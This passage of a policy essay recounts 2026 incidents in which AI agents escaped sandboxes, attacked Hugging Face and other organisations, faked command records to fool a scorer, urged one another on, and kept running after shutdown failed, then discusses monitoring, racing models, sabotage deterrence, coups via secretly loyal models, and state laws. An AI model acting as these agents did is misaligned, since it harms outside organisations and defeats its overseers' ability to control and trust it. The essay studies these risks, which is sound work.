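METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

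The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had the answers to the test, since within four hours they had worked out a general way to generate the hidden text for any task. But from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they spent days on ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so this effort gained them nothing.

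Impossible tasks were a large part of the project. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Some of the agents' methods are more worrying than their aim. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent faked records, appearing to run one command while running another. The investigators found only crude, easily spotted attempts, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a false record written for an automatic scorer can also mislead a human who reads it.

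The agents also influenced each other. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to do so within six minutes. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Once one agent had found a useful method, hundreds of others could use it the same day, which shows that risks from different agents are not always independent.

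OpenAI already had tools that would probably have prevented the attack. When the company later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Software that reads agents' chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. The company had protected its products better than its internal work. Oversight that exempts the leading programs leaves the protection of internal work to their discretion.

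OpenAI and the outside investigators had agreed to examine only agents' behaviour during one week, which left out the earlier message boards, the later intrusion into OpenAI's cluster and the quality of the safeguards. METR has since asked for investigators to have much broader access, including to training data and models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had by then recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, left test environments or faked results.

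### Other escapes

The day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI described a less dramatic incident. An internal model had found a better way to train a small language model, and its instructions were to post the result only to the company's Slack. But the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the sandbox to do so, although nobody had asked it to hack anything, according to the account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

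Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also escaped a sandbox in the spring, but the researchers had told it to try. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that it emailed a researcher and then went beyond its instructions by publishing details of its escape online.

After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The rate was about one run in 23,500, and a developer that runs tests on this scale can expect even behaviour this rare to turn up.

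The models were solving hacking puzzles and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Willison notes that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left them connected to the internet. These circumstances partly excuse Claude's attacks on what it found, and according to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

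*A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) describes a fourth incident with the same cause, which the company had reported by September. The technology site TechSpot reported that the company now conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Both descriptions seem fair, because the open connection was a human mistake, but a well-aligned model should still stop when there are signs that its target is real.

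More cases from OpenAI emerged that month. Agents had posted about 18,000 messages over six weeks on a little-known German wiki, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions (Ars Technica, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, 2026). Another agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after July OpenAI acknowledged dozens of incidents, including some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

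All of those happened before OpenAI tightened its security. In August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Sam Altman said at the time that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark Zvi also quotes.

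In another incident on 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task had no permission to use the internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, while it fixed the gap.

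| Incident | How long it took to notice or stop | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | 11 days from the agents' return to the internet to the alert that exposed them | Agents copied private code, credentials and limited internal data |
| Claude in misconfigured tests, from April | About three months for the earliest case | Unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler |
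| Australian Medicare statistics site, June | OpenAI told the authorities in September | No evidence that agents reached patient records |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | 15 minutes to notice, nearly three hours to stop | None reported |

OpenAI noticed the September escape far sooner than the earlier ones, so the new monitoring seems to have helped. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses training of frontier models", 2026) reports that two of the organisations Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. It also reports that OpenAI considered the September escape less severe than the earlier ones. But the agent escaped even though its training had already penalised this sort of behaviour.

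### Models that suspect a test

Developers test models to learn how they will behave in real work. This is harder to learn if a model can distinguish tests from real work, because it might behave well only where it predicts that someone will check.

The Hugging Face agents reasoned at length about how they were being graded. OpenAI calls this metagaming, and METR counts unwanted metagaming as deceptive behaviour, along with choosing the methods least likely to be detected. In July, metagaming led to more misbehaviour because the agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, which wasn't checking for legitimacy.

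A model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well when it is sure a task is real, but the test can't show this. Developers can compare the test results with records of real use, but serious misbehaviour is rarer and harder to spot there.

The Claude incidents show the opposite problem, in which models attacked real companies after being told that the companies were part of a simulation. A model that treats every situation as a possible test might behave better because somebody may be watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake, and it is hard to predict which.

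### Christiano's warning and the case for calm

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback, has warned for years of an AI takeover. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that training pushes models towards what people can measure instead of what people want, and that some models may come to seek influence over people.

The Hugging Face agents fit the first half of this argument closely. They pursued a score that no longer meant anything, used methods that nobody wanted, and recruited each other to do it. The step from there to a takeover is more speculative. The usual reasoning is that controlling the scorer helps a model score well, and controlling the people who could correct the scorer would help even more. A capable enough model might therefore seek power only as a means to a higher score. In July the agents tried to manipulate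 the scorer, but they showed little sign of seeking control over the people who could correct it.

Some researchers saw the attack as a sign of worse to come. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, who has long warned of human extinction from AI, calling the attack a warning shot "to not make them smarter". In Booth's article, Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one.

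Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that predates these incidents. They think people can control AI without perfectly aligned models, with the methods that make other complex systems safe, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to try a system on less important work before trusting it with anything critical, which would expose unreliable models early. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

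Several security specialists described the 2026 incidents similarly. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that one connected to a download service was never sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. McKerchar (2026), of the security company Sophos, argued that what happened was mostly a containment failure and that well-established security practices still determine the outcome. John Thickstun of Cornell University said in the ABC News article that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money, because investors take them as signs that the models are powerful.

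An expert quoted by Scientific American said the model had "not gone rogue" because it had done what it was asked, by cheating. This is partly right, since OpenAI had asked for hacking and had turned off safeguards. But attacking Hugging Face was not part of the ExploitGym task, and some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. The behaviour also appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet tried to break through its network restrictions, and in September, an agent working on a research question did break through them.

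Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument holds up well. Ordinary safeguards would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack, and better monitoring caught the September escape within minutes. Their second argument is weaker inside a laboratory, because these models caused damage during training and testing, before anyone had decided to trust them. A developer has to run a model to learn how it behaves, so it cannot wait until the model has proved reliable, as a hospital can.

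Containment is also a continuing effort for the company, which has to keep its safeguards working as the models improve. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening internally for some time, and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might try.

### What stood between these incidents and a catastrophe

The agents were after a test score, so they had no reason to keep going once the tests ended. They also made little effort to avoid attention. They crashed an important internal service and filled a public wiki with thousands of messages. An agent with a long-term aim would have more reason to stay quiet and wait. METR found that the agents of early 2026 were poor at stealth.

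People could still stop the agents, and OpenAI shut down the tests and locked away the main model's weights once it understood what was happening. That ability separates a bad security incident from full loss of control, and METR expected it to change the fastest. Agents with administrator access to a research cluster, which OpenAI's briefly had in July, would be well placed to hide if they were better at it and had a reason to.

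The agents also had little chance to hurt anyone physically. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Sotos argues that a machine needs tools, and these agents had computers and stolen passwords but no laboratory. A rogue deployment could probably cause mass death quickly only if it attacked infrastructure, had help from people, or if military and industrial systems already depended on AI. A lasting loss of control could happen more quietly, if a company kept handing work to agents it could no longer check.

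The agents' harmless aim is the least dependable of these protections. It came from the training tasks without OpenAI choosing it, and different tasks could produce a worse aim. The ability to stop agents is a real safeguard as long as the company keeps improving it and uses it on internal work.

The first premise is therefore sound as a claim about what could happen. In 2026, models that no outsider could obtain escaped their developer's control and attacked other organisations without human direction. Nobody can calculate q, the earlier formula's term for a frontier program's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from these near misses without knowing how often the remaining steps would follow. But the incidents do justify a higher estimate of q than someone would have made if they thought models never act this way outside contrived experiments.

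To prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a rule would have to govern how a developer contains and monitors its models while it trains and tests them. Controls on outsiders would not have stopped that attack, and neither would a duty to test models before release, because the main model was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. More testing could have added to the danger, since the agents escaped during a safety test.

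## How exemption affects rivalry and the concentration of power

Keeping a powerful model away from criminals does not fix a faulty sandbox at OpenAI. But controls on third parties could still change the risk inside frontier programs indirectly, because managers decide how much time to spend on safety partly by looking at their competitors. Managers may feel able to slow down if the controls remove competitors, or they may hurry if the controls make a lead more valuable. The argument against the exemption assumes that controls on third parties do not reduce the danger at the frontier, so it depends on which effect is larger.

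### What the leaders gain from fewer followers

Developers often disagree about whether a new model is safe, and one of them going ahead may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 65 percent, but with only two developers it is 19 percent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, where the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some of the people behind these projects dismissed safety concerns. Few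 of the projects can have been near the frontier, but cheaper computing or stolen weights could help more of them reach it.

Controls on chips, weights and distillation may reduce the pressure that competitors put on the leading laboratories. A laboratory that expects followers to match its latest model within months may lose customers if it pauses to study the model. A deal between two governments is also easier to reach than one among twenty, which might fail if a single government refused.

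The effects on rivalry and the concentration of power depend on which programs the controls restrict. Anthropic competes mainly with OpenAI and Google, and American programs compete mainly with Chinese ones. A joint US-Chinese regime would exempt all of them.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how the number of competitors could affect safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

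c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. A team can therefore win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's choice affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that cuts the most corners wins.

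A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's victory, so the benefit is εse/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n because each team has a 1 in n chance of winning. The team stops cutting safety when the benefit and the cost are equal, which gives

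s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the team takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 19% |
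| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Disaster is less likely when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them, but more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead.

Adding teams generally makes a disaster more likely, but it can make one less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because at least one team is probably good enough to win safely. But with e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk with two teams is already down to about 5 percent.

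The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability is probably the closest to 2026, since companies publish benchmark scores and outsiders track them, although nobody sees a rival's unreleased models clearly. In this version the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-best team. If e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent, whether there are two teams or two hundred. Extra teams add danger only because one of them might turn out to be a close second.

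This weakens the hope that an exempting regime will calm the race. A regime that restrained everyone except the two strongest competitors would leave Δ unchanged. It could still help later by keeping out a third country or company that would otherwise have caught up, but the close competition of 2026 is among programs that the regime would exempt.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, each team chooses its safety level once, while real developers keep adjusting theirs. Only the winner can cause a disaster, though in reality a program in second place could also lose control of a model. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, and precautions only slow a team down, though they can also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications. The percentages depend on values of µ and e that nobody can measure, so they are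 not forecasts. The model is still useful for showing that q, a frontier program's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe in the earlier arithmetic, depends partly on how close the program's rivals are and how much its team minds losing to them.

### When a lead becomes worth more

Controls on outsiders could also change how much a team minds losing. Coming second is a disappointment if everyone catches up within months, but it could mean lasting dependence on the winner if controls keep a new ability in one place for years. Enmity (e) would then be higher. In the model with µ = 2 and full knowledge, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 percent chance of disaster. With two teams and twice the enmity, the chance is still 42 percent, because the added enmity cancels almost all the benefit of having fewer teams.

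Whether e would rise depends on who counts as an outsider. Under a joint US-Chinese regime, each power would remain free to catch up with the other, so a lead by either would last about as long as before. American controls on chips and distillation, by contrast, aim to prolong the US lead over China, and if they succeed, Beijing will have more to fear.

Controls on spread also require secrecy. Laboratories have to secure their model weights, vet their staff and publish less about their methods. In the racing model, ignorance of rivals' progress makes everyone safer. But the model leaves out outsiders who might notice a mistake, as happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

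Their paper describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence. A country that races may lose, since at most one can win, and it will have helped create the race it lost. The United States is not guaranteed to win.

The race could also lead to war. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two sides might each believe that they would win. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which makes the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

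Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

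The remaining danger is loss of control. Developing AGI is faster and easier without worrying about its safety, so a race favors the developers who worry least. A race also leaves less time for research on controlling such systems, takes people and money away from that research, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

These are arguments against racing, but an exempting regime only permits a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the talk about a race comes from the American technology industry. The United States is also willing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which doesn't look much like an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will start racing if it becomes convinced that the United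 States already is. American officials make this more likely when they present controls on outsiders as a way to protect their country's lead, as Bessent did in May.

For now, controls on third parties probably change the risk inside frontier programs only a little. They may lower it later by keeping new competitors out, or raise it if one power uses them to hold back the other. The assumption that they don't reduce the danger is therefore roughly right for a regime that exempts both powers, because although competition matters, the main competitors are exempt.

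### Do the leaders spend a lead on caution?

A long-standing argument for staying ahead is that the leader has room to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for a healthy lead, because it could then give up part of that lead if it needed more time for safety. He argued that Washington could also use that position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

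The racing model supports the first part of this, since the leader takes more precautions as Δ grows. But the team in the model only uses its lead to win, so once it is sure of winning, it has no reason to take risks. A real company can use a lead to gain customers or raise money, and a real government can use one to gain military power. Real competition also has no finishing line. A company that is ahead today can fall behind next year, so it may never feel secure enough to give up some of its lead to take more precautions.

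Rendall and colleagues also doubt the rest of Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that Beijing would then accept American terms or the United States could disarm it with tolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has promised global dominance in AI but shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

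The companies' record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic used its lead in hacking ability to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, giving up early sales to do so. But it kept developing stronger models and released Mythos 5 about two months later, so the delay protected outsiders' software without slowing frontier development. OpenAI had close competitors but still interrupted its training in August and again in September, after its agents had escaped. Accidents therefore seem to have been a stronger reason for caution than a lead over competitors. Two companies in one year are limited evidence, but their behaviour gives little support to the idea that a program will slow down merely because it can.

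### Nonproliferation combined with the threat of sabotage

A policy can restrict outsiders and still address the leading AI programs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one set of measures for terrorists and small "pariah" states and another for the great powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google.

For outsiders, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend familiar controls on chips, model weights and dangerous requests. The great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

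According to the reasoning behind MAIM, a state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger every country, and a state that kept control might use it to dominate the others. Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected them to try would have less reason to start.

Sabotage could begin with spying and escalate in stages. Hackers or insiders might secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, a state might openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and then use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to explain these stages to each other in advance so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want large data centres far from cities.

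They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Competition might still tempt people to try if officials came to see a double-digit percentage chance of catastrophe as better than losing to a rival. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

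Threats can influence great powers, but terrorists may ignore them, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do. Controls on outsiders also help the threats work, because a reckless regime with a large stock of smuggled chips might ignore the threats too.

Strictly speaking, frontier programs would still be exempt under MAIM, since a threat is neither a law nor an agreement. But the threat would give their governments a reason to restrain them, which a protocol aimed only at non-state actors would not. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threats will eventually push the powers towards inspections and shared off-switches, which could become binding limits.

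### Why sabotage may not work

Some critics doubt the threat would deter anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

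Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter, because it slows the project down and diverts money from research to protecting data centres. They also argue that AI projects are currently easy to sabotage, because most laboratories are poorly protected and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. This is a fair answer to the doubt about deterrence, but it makes the scheme look more like a long campaign of attacks than a stable standoff.

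A saboteur also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. A country that missed such an advance could lose the race without knowing it, while one that mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for an attempt at superintelligence might attack needlessly. If both sides knew this, each might strike early for fear that the other was about to. Spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

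Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there may be no clear moment at which an attack is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous research is a clear enough line, and that a vague threat can also work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without giving an exact threshold, and no rival has tested it. But AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the leading companies in early 2026. A foreign intelligence service would have trouble telling a laboratory that had automated most of its research from one that had automated all of it, so Mazarr seems to be right, at least, that the line is unclear.

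*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that the threats work only if the important decision-makers already believe in them, and some will always be unaware of them. Better chips and algorithms would also make powerful AI easier to build in places that are harder to watch, so the arrangement would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject it on these grounds, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war and a delay would give researchers more time to solve technical problems.

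The two halves of the scheme also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the projects. A laboratory cannot easily aim for a level between the two, because criminals can buy or copy the methods of intelligence services, and repairing a flaw shuts out both groups. Inspections by agreement would avoid the conflict, but they would require the two powers to have the trust that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

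The threat of sabotage is also poorly suited to preventing accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than a bid for dominance, and the company took weeks to understand what they were doing, so a foreign government would have had little chance of stopping them in time. Covert sabotage could even cause an accident, since corrupted training data might make a model behave in ways its developers did not expect and could not explain.

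Mazarr instead proposes that each country promise not to attack the other's AI programs, while monitoring them closely, keeping pace with them, and protecting its own infrastructure well enough to survive an attack. This would make war less likely if both sides believed the promises. It would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model, though better-protected power grids and hospitals would limit the damage. Like regimes that exempt the leading programs, it places no limit on what those programs build.

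### Deliberate harm by the exempt powers

A frontier program can also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its owners want. Controls aimed at terrorists rest on the assumption that the governments and companies with the most powerful models will not use them to attack others or take power at home.

In the report "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. In the past, this required soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would not face such refusals.

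The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, might train a model to obey them while appearing to serve its customers. If an army then used the model to run its robots or communications, every test might miss the hidden loyalty, and the army might discover it only during the coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe a slower route, in which a few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gather power until nobody can stop them.

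A monopoly on capability matters most for this slower route, since the advantage disappears if the group's opponents have similar capabilities. Secret loyalties also become more dangerous when every ministry and army unit buys from the same supplier. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines depends less on a monopoly, because a president could do it with models that many companies sell, as long as the models were good enough and followed orders.

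A coup would not always count as an acute catastrophic risk in the sense used here, because people would still be in control, even if very few. It would count if the new rulers killed on a large scale or rushed to deploy systems they could not control. Many people would still regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could protect the country from foreign dictators but also empower dictators at home. Surveillance does not need the best models, so controls on the spread of AI would do little to prevent it.

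The risk from military use is more clearly acute. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish weapons that would upset nuclear deterrence from weapons that would let a state defeat others without upsetting it, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. AI might upset deterrence by, for instance, revealing the positions of nuclear submarines, as in Bostrom's first-strike example. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. But a government that merely believed its submarines were exposed might be quicker to launch in a crisis.

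If the United States and China stay close in AI capability, neither has a monopoly, and each can threaten to retaliate against the other. Countries outside the regime have no such protection. Controls on third parties would deny these countries models they might use to attack others, but also models they might use to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A government with the only copy of a model like Mythos Preview could keep the flaws it found secret and use them against foreign power grids or banks. State-backed groups have carried out AI-assisted attacks with models that anyone could buy, so such attacks don't require a monopoly, but a monopoly would make the targets easier to hit.

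Some checks could survive even if only a few programs had the best models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let independent experts audit them for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. They also want more than one institution to have access to the most capable systems. A legislature or court with its own access would be better able to notice what a president was doing with AI, and to resist it.

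Buying from several suppliers works against one supposed benefit of controls on outsiders, which is that they keep the number of developers small. In the racing model, fewer developers are usually safer, but having fewer also makes it easier for one of them to gain power over everyone else. It may be possible to avoid part of this trade-off by keeping the number of developers small while giving many institutions access to their models and the right to inspect them. Other countries could have access for defensive work on the same terms. An exempting regime would allow all of this but not require it, and the people who would have to share their access have the most to gain from keeping it to themselves.

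## Whether domestic law, voluntary commitments and self-interest fill the gap

A US-Chinese agreement could safely exempt the frontier programs if something else already restrained them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union deal with internal deployment, six American companies have made safety promises to the White House, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also have reason to be careful, because nobody gains from losing control of their own AI. The argument against the exemption depends on the assumption that all this together is not enough.

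### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Their provisions on internal use are nearly the same. The main duties in both laws fall on large developers, which in California means companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

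Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. It must review its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services or to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but the public does not see them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that officials get the summaries without the underlying test results, and that neither law provides a way to check whether a summary is accurate.

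The company also writes the plan itself. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that both laws require a company to follow its plan but set no minimum standard for what the plan contains. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by promising less. A company that promised to stop training at some level of danger would violate the law by continuing, but it could first rewrite the plan, as long as it published the change within 30 days. Because the company can lawfully drop the limit, the limit is not binding in the sense used here.

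In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to all of California's requirements, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Neither law lets an official stop a training run or switch off an internal model.

The reports can also come too late. Delaney and colleagues found that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A developer that reports every three months could use such a model internally and announce it publicly before any summary covered it. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, with an argument for why that use is safe. Their template covers both misbehaving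 AI and malicious employees. For each, the company would describe the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, much as METR did in its study of four companies. It would report, for example, how often it had caught the model cheating, what permissions the model had, and how well the monitoring worked in tests. Most of this goes beyond what either state requires.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked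 Hugging Face, and they faked records mainly to fool an automatic scorer, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report, even though the incident was probably the clearest warning of the year.

California also protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents if they report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. New York's law has no equivalent. This protection may matter more than the summaries, since an employee might be the only person outside management who knows that a dangerous model exists.

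### Why internal models are hard to regulate

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the laws and bills they compare. One is scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so it is unclear how much internal use triggers the review. A company might start using a model as an experiment, then to check some code, then to run much of its research, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

Another gap arises because companies assess models at fixed times, while the models keep changing. Customers want a stable product, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into several versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the company need not have disclosed anything if it judged each adjustment too small to matter.

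The remaining gap is that officials may not know an internal model exists. People notice a released model because customers complain about it and researchers test it, but an internal model produces no such signs. New York will at least require large developers to register, which tells officials who the developers are but not what models they have.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Department of Energy strong powers to demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without approval would apply only when the model left the developer's custody, so it would not cover models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper think a company could break the disclosure rule for years with an internal system and go unnoticed unless an employee spoke up.

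These gaps have some justification. Researchers who use a model in their work are often also testing it, and treating every such use as deployment would burden a lot of harmless work. But the internal versions may be more dangerous than the public ones, because companies use some models in-house without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and give them permissions that no customer gets, such as changing code or starting training runs.

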